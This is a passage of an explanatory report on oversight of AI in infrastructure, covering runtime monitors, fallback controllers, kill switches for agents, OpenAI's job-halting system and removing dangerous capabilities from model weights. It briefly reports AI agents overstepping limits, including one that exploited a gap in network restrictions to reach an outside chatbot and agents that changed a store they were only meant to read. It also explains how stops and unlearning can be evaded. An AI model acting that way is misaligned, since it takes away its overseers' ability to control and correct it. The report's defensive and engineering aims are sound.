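The difficulty is knowing when to switch. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system within its limits. Once the complex controller has taken the system out of that region, switching no longer helps. The monitor therefore has to look ahead to the next check. If R is the recoverable region and Reach(x) is every state that the system could get to from state x before the next check, whatever the complex controller does, then the complex controller may stay in charge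 at x only if

Reach(x) ⊆ R.

The tank makes this concrete. It overflows above 5.0 m, the level can rise by at most 0.1 m per minute, and the inlet valve takes three minutes to close. During those three minutes the level may rise another 0.3 m, so the simple controller can prevent an overflow only if it starts closing the valve at 4.7 m or below. The monitor reads the level once a minute, and the level can rise 0.1 m between readings. Control must therefore pass to the simple controller when a check finds the level at 4.6 m:

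5.0 − 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 4.6.

Suppose the reading at noon is 4.59 m, just below the threshold, and the AI keeps control. By 12:01 the level may be 4.69 m. The simple controller takes over and closes the valve, and at 12:04 the level is at most 4.99 m. With a threshold of 4.7 m, the monitor could have read 4.69 m at noon and 4.79 m a minute later, and by 12:04 the water could have reached 5.09 m. (The real rise would be smaller, because less water enters as the valve closes, but a safety calculation should not count on that.)

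The threshold is reliable only if the numbers used to calculate it are correct. If the gauge can be wrong by 0.05 m, the threshold has to drop to 4.55 m. If a second inlet can double the rate of rise, the threshold has to drop to 4.2 m, and if the designer overlooks that inlet, the monitor will switch too late. The monitor also needs its own gauge, and the simple controller needs its own path to the valve, as in the table above.

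The monitor in this example uses no information about the AI. It works whether the model has a bug, has received bad data or is under an attacker's control, as long as the tank can't fill faster than the designer assumed. The switch happens automatically, and the AI's other functions, such as leak detection, keep running.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If it returned control as soon as the level fell to 4.59 m, the two controllers might alternate every few minutes. Nesti and colleagues warn that such alternation can make a system unstable, and suggest remedies such as hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for taking control and returning it. The utility might return control to the AI only below 4.0 m, and keep the AI off if this happens twice in a day.

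The recoverable region is harder to find for equipment with more complicated behavior. Nesti and colleagues discuss mathematical methods that produce a region guaranteed to lie inside the true one, which is safe but may be smaller than necessary. When they could not write equations that covered every hazard, they used simple limits on speed and distance from obstacles. They tested the architecture on two laboratory systems, a small wheeled rover and an inverted pendulum, which falls over within moments if control fails. They report that the fallback prevented faults caused by the neural networks. A pumping station can fail in more ways than either of these systems.

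The design runs both controllers on one chip. A layer of software keeps the neural network apart from the safe controller, the monitor and the connections to sensors and motors. If this layer detects abnormal behavior in the part that holds the network, it can shut that part down and restore a trusted backup. Using one chip saves space and weight, but a failure of the chip or its power supply would presumably stop both controllers.

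The simple controller does not have to do everything that the AI did, a point that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasizes. The utility's simple controller could ignore electricity prices and tomorrow's demand as long as it kept the tank from overflowing or running dry. The paper describes Simplex as separating "capability" from "authority", because the AI proposes actions but can affect the equipment only when the monitor allows it. The paper also describes shielding, a related method that rejects or modifies single commands and leaves the AI in charge. A shield on the tank would reject commands to open the valve further when the water is near the limit, and accept every other command.

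A second copy of the AI would be a poor choice for the simple controller, because it would probably fail in the same situations. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this argument for learned components in general and recommends backups that use different algorithms or different kinds of sensors.

Simplex works less well for functions without a physical state, such as paying suppliers, because no equation describes which mistaken payments the utility can recover from. A guard on the payment function can still be useful by blocking payments above $50,000 and payments to suppliers who are not on a list. But it can't determine whether the plant needed the $40,000 of chlorine that the AI ordered.

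### What CISA asks of operators

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies covers AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies ask operators to keep AI away from direct control where they can, and to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop because of concerns about safety and delay. They distinguish passive systems, whose recommendations can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes, from active systems, which directly influence control and where problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI updates the control logic itself, the agencies want thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to trigger human intervention.

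They also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI, so that the AI has no standing access into the plant's network. Their example is a predictive maintenance system that can read plant data but not write to it. Such a system can give bad advice but cannot turn it into a command, however the model behaves. Plants should also log the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines, so that after a stop, staff could see which valve settings came from the AI.

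Under the voluntary guidance, operators should set thresholds at which a process falls back to a non-AI system, for example when the AI's performance drops too low. Their safety procedures and incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Operators choose the thresholds themselves. For the tank, the threshold follows from its size and the speed of the valve. For a maintenance forecast, a utility would have to decide how many false alarms it can tolerate.

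### Do people simply accept the advice?

The main objection to relying on a human in the loop is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it. If operators approve every suggestion, a function that only advises has the same effect as one that commands.

John McDermid, a safety engineer, argues in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) that people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skill, and that the knowledge must come from outside the system. A judge who receives a sentencing recommendation can consult case law, but an operator who can monitor a tank only through the AI's summary has nothing to compare its suggestion with and may end up "simply clicking 'OK'". McDermid also cites evidence that people may lose concentration and be unwilling to override technology they have learned to trust.

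People who are not biased can behave the same way when they are short of time. An operator who receives 40 suggestions an hour and needs three minutes to check each one would need two hours to check them all, so at least half will go through unchecked or wait in a queue.

Road accidents give some support to the objection. Tesla's Autopilot requires the driver to monitor it actively. Ladkin cites at least two fatal crashes in which the car failed to recognize an obstacle, a truck in one case and a metal guardrail in the other, and the driver did not react. But investigators studied these crashes because people died, so they can't show how often drivers catch or miss errors. McDermid relies on expert judgment and gives no rate either.

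A utility can measure the rate among its own staff with a controlled trial. It randomly assigns operators to two groups and gives both the same 100 recorded situations on a simulator. Only one group sees the AI's suggestions, which are wrong in 20 of the situations. Suppose that in those 20 situations the unaided operators choose a wrong setting twice on average, and the aided operators nine times. The wrong suggestions have then caused about seven errors per operator. Good suggestions in the other 80 situations may have prevented more errors than that. If they prevented twelve per operator, the AI has reduced errors overall, but the utility should check whether the seven errors it caused are more dangerous than the twelve it prevented.

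The separation is still useful when operators have automation bias. An operator who has approved bad settings all morning can stop the AI at noon and keep operating the valve, because the command path never ran through the AI. But the bias removes the protection that the operator was supposed to provide before noon. An independent safety system or a Simplex monitor can supply some of that protection, since neither depends on anyone paying attention. Showing operators the raw gauge readings, or asking them to enter their own setting before they see the AI's, should also help. If a trial shows that staff still approve nearly everything, the utility should treat the function as directive and guard it accordingly.

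### What separation costs

One drawback in the tank example is that, with a threshold of 4.6 m, the AI can't use the top 0.4 m, or 8 percent of the tank's depth, even on days when it would have handled the level perfectly. To be safe, the threshold has to assume the fastest possible rise rather than the current rate, because the AI could open the valve fully a moment after the check. A valve that closes in one minute would raise the threshold to 4.8 m, while checking every ten seconds would raise it only to about 4.68 m, so the valve is the better purchase if the utility wants the space back.

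The same trade-off appears in more complex machinery. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that controllers with a stability proof tend to be conservative, and that the complex controller's freedom depends on how closely the certified region fits the true one. Its method recovers some performance for mobile robots by switching between several safe controllers according to the situation. An earlier variant, described in *Synergistic Simplex*, lets the safe controller pass limited information to the complex one, so that the monitor makes fewer unnecessary switches. Both methods complicate the part of the system that was meant to be simple.

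Human approval takes time. If the AI needs permission to close the inlet valve and the operator takes two minutes to answer, the water level may rise 0.2 m. The utility could let the AI close the valve without approval and require approval only for opening it, though an AI that kept closing the valve would eventually leave customers without water. CSIRO acknowledges that its on-off switch may cause problems in near-real-time systems, because performance may suffer if users keep switching the AI on and off.

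Some decisions must be made too quickly for anyone to approve them. For these, McDermid suggests an automated off switch, like those in computerized stock markets, which suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. Engineers then have to show in advance that the switch detects trouble reliably, acts in time and does no harm by acting. That work is expensive, as are the second gauge and the separate engineering team, and it makes most sense for functions that can do damage within minutes. The chlorine warning probably needs just a credential that can only read the stock levels, as long as no program orders chemicals based on the warning.

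## Choosing where to cut and how much to cut

How narrow a stop can be depends on where it acts. Cutting the power to a server stops everything running on it, while revoking a payment credential stops only payments. A designer therefore has to know where the system can be stopped, and who controls each of those points, before promising a narrow stop.

### The six stop sites

Perez lists six places where a running agent can be stopped. Different organizations usually control them, and something still continues after a stop at any one of them.

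| Stop site | Who usually controls it | What a stop achieves | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | The model produces nothing further | Instructions it has already issued may still take effect |
| Tool interfaces, through which the harness acts on other systems | Deployer | The agent loses a tool | The harness may retry, use another tool or find another route |
| The harness's server | Deployer or cloud company | The harness stops | The harness can start again elsewhere, and the model still serves everyone else |
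| The model's servers | Developer | The model stops answering requests | The harness keeps running, with tool calls already on their way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Whoever is refused the processors can't run a model on them | Processors already sold keep working, because export controls cover buying them and not using them |
| The power supply | Electricity company or data center | All equipment on that supply stops | Effects elsewhere remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs |

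The list is not exhaustive. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Perez counts that channel as another place to intervene.

Suppose the water utility's purchasing agent starts paying a supplier twice for each delivery. The utility can stop the agent from paying directly by revoking its bank credential, but if the agent can also send email, it may ask the accounts department to make the payments by hand. A program built to finish a task may well try the next available method, even without any malicious intent. The utility therefore has to list the other routes to a payment before it relies on closing one.

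Cutting at the other sites would be less precise. If the developer refused the agent's requests, the stock warnings would stop too. Shutting down the harness's server would stop anything else the utility runs on that machine, and shutting down the model's servers would cut off other customers in response to one utility's duplicate payment.

Stopping the processors or cutting the power is even less selective. Perez describes proposals for processors that work only while the manufacturer or a regulator keeps renewing a license. Such a chip would stop by default, which would help if an operator ignored an order, but a missed renewal could also stop a hospital's scheduling system. Cutting the power works even if the software doesn't respond to a shutdown command. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists shutdown as a last resort and calls it relatively straightforward,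 technically, if the AI systems are all inside data centers. But a power cut might destroy the logs the utility would need to trace its duplicate payments.

When only one function is faulty, the tool interface is usually the best place to cut first, because the deployer controls it and can cut there without changing the rest of the agent. The utility should also be ready to stop the agent at the harness's server in case it finds another route.

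### What a stop can cover

Developers can easily stop service to one customer, because they issue each customer's keys. The deployer usually has to stop individual users. If the customer is a utility, for example, the developer sees one account for the whole utility, while the utility knows which operator is logged in. Anthropic had the same problem in June 2026, when it could restore Mythos 5 to approved organizations but had been unable to exclude individual foreign nationals.

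A region is hard to define because it can mean the country where the user is, where the customer is registered or where the server is. A utility in Ohio that sends its requests through a contractor in Ireland might lose service in a shutdown aimed at Europe and keep it in one aimed at the United States.

Staff can disable an agent's whole tool or only one permission. The utility could remove the banking tool, or it could remove only the permission to send money, so that the agent can still read the account balance. Staff could also lower the agent's payment limit. If the agent can pay at most $500 without approval, it can still pay small bills on time, but a duplicated chlorine payment of $40,000 would need approval.

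A stop can also cover a pattern of use, such as requests that look like a search for flaws in other people's software, whoever sends them. This avoids punishing whole groups of users, but the developer needs a classifier to recognize the pattern, and rare patterns produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million daily requests are dangerous, and the classifier catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.5 percent of the rest. It blocks 99 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so roughly 98 percent of the blocked requests are harmless. That may be a good bargain if one dangerous request can do great damage. It is a poor one if the harmless requests come from a utility that is patching its own control system. (Removing the underlying capability from the model is a different operation, which the next section describes.)

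Stopping one model version is useful when an update introduces a fault. The developer withdraws the new version and sends requests to the old one, so most functions continue with little change. The old version must still be available and work with the harness. If a deployer has rewritten its instructions for the new model, the old one may not follow them correctly.

Staff can combine these scopes. A stop on "payments over $500, by the purchasing agent, on the new model version" covers much less than a stop on any of the three conditions alone. The utility must be able to check each condition at the moment of the stop, and a mistake in any of them lets a faulty payment through.

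### From a rate limit to full withdrawal

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave an early account of the measures that lie between doing nothing and withdrawing a model. They wrote for developers who discover a danger after release, and they divided the possible responses into five kinds:

- limits on how often anyone can use the model, such as a maximum number of outputs per hour
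- blocks on particular users or groups
- restrictions on capabilities or features, for example by filtering outputs or shortening the text a model can take in
- bans on certain uses, such as high-stakes applications
- shutdown, up to removing the model from the market or destroying it

This order runs roughly from mild to severe, but developers don't have to follow it step by step. O'Brien and colleagues describe a set of tools from which developers choose according to the threat. A rate limit slows a campaign that depends on volume, such as mass-produced misinformation. It does little against someone who wants the design of a dangerous pathogen, because one good answer may be enough. For that threat, O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering outputs.

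In their fictional worked example, a company raises its hourly limit on customer requests, and agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour become practical. Journalists then find that people are using such agents to destabilize a small country's government, while other agents are stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies. It contacts other safety-critical customers to discuss alternatives, and lifts the limit some months later, after identifying the attackers and adding restrictions.

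The exemption is the most useful part for infrastructure, but the customer has to arrange it before the emergency. Exempt customers' keys also become a target, because an attacker who steals one escapes the limit. O'Brien and colleagues intend the exemption for customers who use the model in narrow contexts. A developer could enforce this by exempting only the key for one function, such as emergency dispatch, and limiting the customer's other keys like everyone else's. A ban on high-stakes uses, by contrast, first cuts off hospitals and utilities, which may find it hardest to do without the service.

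Later work has mostly adopted the list and added to it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats the measures as points on a spectrum, which developers can combine, and adds that they need continuous logging and thresholds set in advance. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* extends the severe end to systems that have escaped control. It includes methods for locating those systems and circuit breakers to keep failures from spreading through power grids, stock markets and supply chains. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the government order developers to slow, suspend or shut down a system.

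Companies have put less of this into their published safety policies. Perez found that none of the policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provides for halting a model that is already running. Microsoft goes somewhat further in its 2022 internal standard by asking teams to describe how they would turn features off and how long the change would take to reach every user. The delay matters because a switch that takes six hours to reach every user is too slow for a fault that does its damage in ten minutes.

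Choosing a step is hardest when staff don't know how far the fault extends. Suppose the utility is 90 percent sure that the fault affects only payments. If it is wrong, the rest of the agent will do $50,000 of damage an hour, while stopping the rest of the agent costs $2,000 an hour in staff time. If p is the probability that the narrow stop is enough, L the hourly damage if it is not, and C the hourly cost of the wider stop, then the wider stop is better when

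(1 − p) × L > C.

Here 0.1 × $50,000 is $5,000, which is more than $2,000, so the utility should stop the whole agent for now. Once staff are more than 96 percent sure that only payments are affected, they should switch the rest back on. The probabilities will be guesses, but the calculation shows why it can be right to start with a broad shutdown and narrow it within the hour.

### How trading firms cancel selected orders

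Financial markets already have a selective stop, and the law requires it to work. Computer programs do much of the trading, placing orders at high speed, and a faulty program can place many bad orders before anyone notices. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities regulator, considers an effective stop essential, particularly when an algorithm is not behaving as expected.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets rules for firms engaged in algorithmic trading. Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses, including orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The regulation calls this "kill functionality", though the firm must be able to use it on a small part of its business as well as on the whole. The firm must also be able to identify which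 algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

After a firm cancels its orders, an algorithm that is still running could replace them almost at once. Under other rules, a firm that lets clients trade directly under its own trading code must be able to block orders from particular individuals automatically, as well as cancel them. Trading venues also have controls, set out in the handbook of the FCA, the UK's financial regulator. Venues limit how many orders each member can send per second, and they can suspend a member or a single trader. They can also cancel a member's orders at its request if it is technically unable to delete them itself. So if the firm's own stop fails, the venue can still act. The utility could ask its bank for the same service.

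### Why attribution has to come first

Firms must identify who is responsible for each order because they cannot cancel orders selectively without knowing this. The European Commission explains in the regulation's preamble that, for a withdrawal of orders to be effective, the firm must always know which algorithms, traders or clients are responsible for an order.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 open orders and a faulty algorithm placed 200 of them. The firm has labeled most orders with their source, but 60 have no label, and 15 of those 60 came from the faulty algorithm. Staff have three options:

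| What staff cancel | Faulty orders left open | Sound orders canceled |
|---|---|---|
| Only orders labeled as the faulty algorithm's | 15 | 0 |
| Those orders and all unlabeled ones | 0 | 45 |
| Everything | 0 | 800 |

With complete labels, the firm could cancel only the 200 faulty orders. Wherever a label is missing, the firm must choose between stopping too little and stopping too much. With no labels, it can only cancel everything or nothing. Anthropic was close to that position in June 2026 because it could not sort requests by nationality.

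The firm has to attach the label when it creates the order. Article 12 covers only unexecuted orders, and many would be executed before staff could work out where each one came from. The label also has to stay attached through each handover. If the utility's agent and its accounts staff send payments through the same bank login, the bank can't tell them apart, even if the utility can from its own records. Something other than the agent should attach the label, since a faulty agent may label its own actions wrongly.

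An AI agent's actions are harder to label than trades. A trading firm sends orders in set formats to a known list of venues, whereas an agent may send an email, change a database and book a delivery within a minute, through three services that record the sender differently or not at all. The utility could start by labeling the actions that move money or equipment and leave the agent's drafts and summaries unlabeled.

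### Emergency controls for agents

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on autonomous agents on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems acted without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim, with formal guidance to follow. The NCSC's central instruction on emergencies, quoted in Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, is that organizations "should always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt an agent immediately.

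The NCSC recognizes that stopping an agent may take more than ending its process, so it also wants controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the model. In Perez's terms, the three controls act respectively on the harness, its routes to tools and its supply of model output. An organization that has all three can use another if one fails.

Several of the NCSC's other recommendations make a narrow stop possible. Each agent should have its own identity, distinct from those of people and other systems, and only the permissions its task requires. Its credentials should last for the shortest workable time. Suppose the purchasing agent's bank credential expires every 15 minutes and a separate service renews it. The utility can then stop payments within 15 minutes by not renewing the credential, even if nobody can reach the server. The NCSC also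 suggests a proxy, an intermediary program that adds the credential to each request so that the agent never holds it. Staff can then cut off a tool at the proxy without searching for copies of the credential.

The NCSC encourages organizations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to trace, for example by using internet addresses that third parties can look up. If the addresses used in the July attack had been traceable, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI during the attack, and OpenAI could have used stop sites that Hugging Face couldn't reach.

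### OpenAI's 35-second halt

On November 9, 2026, OpenAI announced a system that stops individual jobs across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers all research work in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

Like the trading rule, the system depends on labels. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works. When a researcher starts a job, the job registers with Control Room under an approved safety case (a documented argument that the work is safe) and receives an ID, which it attaches to every request for model output. Before answering a request, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring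 system has Control Room mark the ID as stopped, and the engine then rejects the job's requests. The job's own code keeps running and may keep sending them.

A job can use several models on several engines, and one engine can serve several jobs. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that the stop applies to a job's ID, so every engine refuses the stopped job while continuing to serve the others. The stop would fail if the job could register again under a new ID. Because each ID belongs to a safety case, OpenAI could presumably refuse to issue more IDs under the same case.

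OpenAI put the check in the inference engine rather than in the code for individual jobs, which researchers write and frequently change. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company considers that code unsuitable for critical protections, whereas all the jobs get their model output through a small number of uniform programs. OpenAI also searches continuously for engines started without the check, because a single one would provide a way around it.

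The 35-second delay comes from caching permissions for a short time, because checking every request afresh would overload the system. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The harm a job can do in 35 seconds depends on what it can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes network barriers that cut its research computers off from the internet, so a job should have little opportunity to do harm outside before it stops. The utility's purchasing agent, however, has to reach a bank. If it sent a payment every five seconds, it could send seven more before the halt took effect.

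The figure also leaves out the time people take to decide. In September, an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the automatic stop OpenAI had counted on never happened, which caused confusion about whether to end the run. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. A faster switch would have helped once someone had decided to use it, but it would not have resolved the confusion.

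If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests until it returns. Engineers call this failing closed, and it prevents anyone from escaping a stop by disabling the system that enforces it. It also means that one fault can halt every job. A research laboratory can accept that risk, but a hospital or water utility that copied the design would introduce a new common-cause failure.

A utility could avoid this by setting a different cache time for each function. Payments might need a fresh permission every time, so they would stop as soon as staff ordered it, but also whenever the control system was down. Leak detection might run for up to ten minutes on its last permission, so it would keep working through a brief outage but could take up to ten minutes to stop when ordered. That delay is tolerable for a function that only advises.

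OpenAI's halt covers research, not the service its customers use. The company has separate systems that can take down a model in that service, but Diario TI notes that OpenAI has not published how fast they work. OpenAI also has not said whether they can stop one of a customer's functions and leave the others running, the detail an infrastructure operator would most want to know.

### Substitute models and downloaded weights

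All the stops that a developer controls work only if the agent needs the developer's model, but a harness with keys for several companies' models can switch to another. If the fault is in the purchasing agent's instructions or records, for example because it reads every invoice twice, a substitute model will probably make the same duplicate payments, and the developer will have stopped only its own model.

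The utility can prevent this by revoking the bank credential, which works whichever model the harness calls, or by controlling which models the harness can reach. The NCSC recommends blocking all network connections by default and permitting only those on an approved list. If that list contains only one model service, the harness can't switch to another over the network. The utility should decide function by function rather than ban switching altogether. Leak detection needs a substitute when its usual model goes down, so it should switch automatically, but payments should switch only after a person approves.

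Developers have even less control over models that people can download. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can stop offering the download, but existing copies will keep working. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their proposals because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable", and they advise developers to be careful even about partners who hold copies.

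Stopping such a model everywhere would mean finding each copy and persuading or forcing its operator to shut it down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests tracking AI systems by their internet addresses and using tools that recognize AI-written text to help find them. These methods are more likely to find a busy public service than a copy on a private server with no outside connection.

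A utility that runs a downloaded model on its own servers controls the model's output, the tool interfaces and both sets of servers, so it can stop one function without asking anyone. It also can't lose the model overnight because of an order to the developer, as users of Fable 5 did. The strictest level in the NCSC's ranking of network restrictions is an agent with no outside connection and a locally hosted model. But if the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can only publish a warning, and the utility's staff have to see the warning and act on it.

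## Switching off one capability inside a model

Developers sometimes need to switch off a single capability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, for every customer. They can filter out requests for it before the model answers, or change the model's weights. Changing the weights matters most for models that people download, because whoever runs a copy can delete any filter that came with it.

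### Why a trained network has no part to unplug

A language model consists of layers of weights. During training, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The training program then calculates the gradient, which shows for every weight whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Training on a page about viruses therefore adjusts the same weights as training on a page about tax law, and nothing in the procedure confines knowledge of virology to particular weights.

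Dangerous and useful abilities also draw on some of the same knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) notes that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon. If a developer removed only the material on weapons, the model might still be able to work out what was missing. But removing all the relevant knowledge would make the model useless for biology.

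A crude method of removing one capability can ruin a model's other abilities, as Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. They tested Qwen3.5, a downloadable model with about 35 billion weights, on two multiple-choice tests where guessing scores about 25 percent. The model scored 83.2 percent on WMDP-Bio, which covers hazardous biology, and 82.4 percent on MMLU, which covers general academic and professional subjects. They then applied gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the hazardous text so that the model gets worse at predicting it. The WMDP-Bio score fell to 25.0 percent, but the MMLU score also fell to 28.1 percent, so the model did little better than guessing on general subjects too.

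### Diverting requests to a weaker model

Diversion avoids this damage because it doesn't change the model's weights. A classifier picks out requests on certain topics, and a weaker model answers them. Fable 5 works this way, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists its topics as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The classifier is separate from the model, so a developer can replace it without retraining the model, and can relax it for approved customers.

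Harmless requests bear much of the cost. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that reduced biology diversions by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Users had been losing the stronger model over questions about lab results and symptoms. Most of the biology questions that Fable 5 had been handing over were apparently ones that Anthropic saw no reason to withhold. (The figure counts diversions, so it doesn't show whether more dangerous requests now get through.)

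The September version, Fable 5.1, divides cybersecurity more finely. It may look for flaws in software but may not develop exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60 percent fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, but attributes part of the drop to this change in what the model may do. A water utility's staff can now ask it to look for flaws in their own control software, a request the June version might have diverted.

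Diverting a request to another model can cause problems for a directive function. Suppose the utility has tested its valve commands with one model, but the classifier sends a request to another because it mentions chlorine. The commands now come from a model that nobody has tested on that valve. The utility's harness should hold them for approval, but it can do so only if the developer reports the switch.

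Fable 5 told users when the weaker model was answering. At launch, however, Anthropic also silently limited the model's help with developing advanced language models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes the outcry that followed. Within days Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limit visible. A silent limit is a poor design for infrastructure, whatever its purpose, because operators can't switch to a fallback if they don't know a function has become worse.

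Diverting requests leaves the capability in the model. Anyone who gets a request past the classifier can use the capability, as Amazon's researchers did in June. Someone who stole the weights could run them without the classifier.

### Unlearning, and how the knowledge returns

Unlearning means changing a trained model's weights to remove something it has learned. A widely used method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It works on the hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. When the model reads hazardous text, RMU trains it to produce a meaningless hidden state, so that later layers have nothing useful to work with. When the model reads ordinary text, RMU trains it to keep the hidden state it had before. The training minimizes

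‖h(hazardous) − c·u‖² + α‖h(ordinary) − h₀(ordinary)‖²,

where h is the current hidden state, h₀ the original one, u a fixed random direction, c the distance to push along it, and α the weight given to preserving ordinary behavior.

This works well at first. Jin and colleagues found that RMU reduced Qwen3.5's score on hazardous biology from 83.2 to 44.1 percent and left its general score at 82.4. They then trained the model further, or fine-tuned it, on 250 million tokens of instructions and answers from which they had removed the life-science material. The hazardous biology score still rose to 78.3 percent. The knowledge must have survived in the weights, because the model could hardly have learned it from the new text.

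*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal with another unlearning method, which trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the target text. Training on about half a million tokens from the removed subject undid most of the effect.

These results count most against unlearning for downloadable models, which anyone can fine-tune. A developer can prevent this kind of reversal by keeping the weights private and not letting customers fine-tune the model. But *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which people recovered unlearned information just by rephrasing their questions.

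### Training a capability into removable weights

Developers can prevent the knowledge from spreading by leaving the dangerous text out of training. Shilov and colleagues say leading developers increasingly do this, but it requires finding all that text, and it leaves no version of the model with the knowledge for people who legitimately need it. Gradient routing instead lets the model learn the material, but only in weights that the developer can later delete.

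Cloud and colleagues did this for language models by first adding spare neurons to some layers. They then trained the model from scratch. At selected words in the target text, they reduced or blocked the adjustments to the original neurons in those layers, so that mainly the spare ones learned. Finally, they deleted the spare neurons and briefly trained the model on ordinary text to repair the damage.

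The researchers first tried to remove the ability to predict stories about forests and trees from a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. When they labeled every such story, leaving those stories out of training held up better against retraining than gradient routing did, but gradient routing removed more of the ability when they missed some labels. They attribute this to absorption. Once the spare neurons have learned about forests from the labeled stories, the model also uses those neurons to predict the unlabeled forest stories. Its errors on them are then small, so the other neurons have less to learn.

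A larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, aimed to remove virology. The researchers selected only 20 tokens, including "DNA", "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons raised the loss, a measure of the error in predicting the next token, by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on general web text. After a short repair and retraining on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the biology text and 0.03 above it on the web text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so that probability was typically about 17 percent lower on the biology text and 3 percent lower on the web text. The removal was selective but small, and retraining on only two examples is a mild test.

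Selective gradient masking is a later version by Shilov and colleagues. It reserves a small part of every layer and applies a different rule to each kind of training text:

- When the text belongs to the target subject, the model uses all its weights to make predictions, but only the reserved weights change.
- When the text is clearly about something else, the program sets the reserved weights to zero, so the other weights learn to work without them.
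- When the label is uncertain, training proceeds as usual.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The previous method blocked the gradient partway through the network, which also distorted the updates to weights in earlier layers. The new method calculates the whole gradient and then discards the part that would change the protected weights.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much leaks past these rules with a 64-million-weight model trained on stories in English and Spanish. When they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled, the protected weights learned only as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, or less than 1 percent of that text. They then removed biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, the resulting model was worse at biology than models trained without the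 biology articles, probably because other articles contain biology too. The method took about 5 or 6 percent more computing. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU.

These models were too small for tests of dangerous abilities, so the results are based on prediction error. Deleting knowledge also can't stop a user from pasting the missing facts into a request, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this.

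### Several switches in one model

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several capabilities at once. In their design, GRAM, each layer has a core that is always on and a small module for each restricted subject. During training, text about a restricted subject always adjusts that subject's module but only sometimes adjusts the core. They trained a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module was a tenth the size of the core. The four modules can be switched on or off in 2⁴ = 16 combinations after one training run, whereas leaving out data would require training a separate model for each combination.

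The score for what remains is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well. In a small test with children's stories, the GRAM model scored 0.95 on the topics it kept and 0.61 on one it had removed. A model that had never read stories on the removed topic scored 0.65 on it. The score for a removed topic stays above zero because general knowledge of the language is enough to predict much of the text.

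In the tests with realistic subjects, the 800-million-weight model performed nearly as well on general text as one trained on everything. When half the training text had no labels, it scored 0.60 on removed subjects, while models trained on filtered data scored 0.85 because they had learned from the material the filter missed. Roland and colleagues then trained versions from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Larger models lost more of the removed ability, and it was harder to restore through retraining. However, the retraining used only about half a million tokens, and the two largest sizes had one run each.

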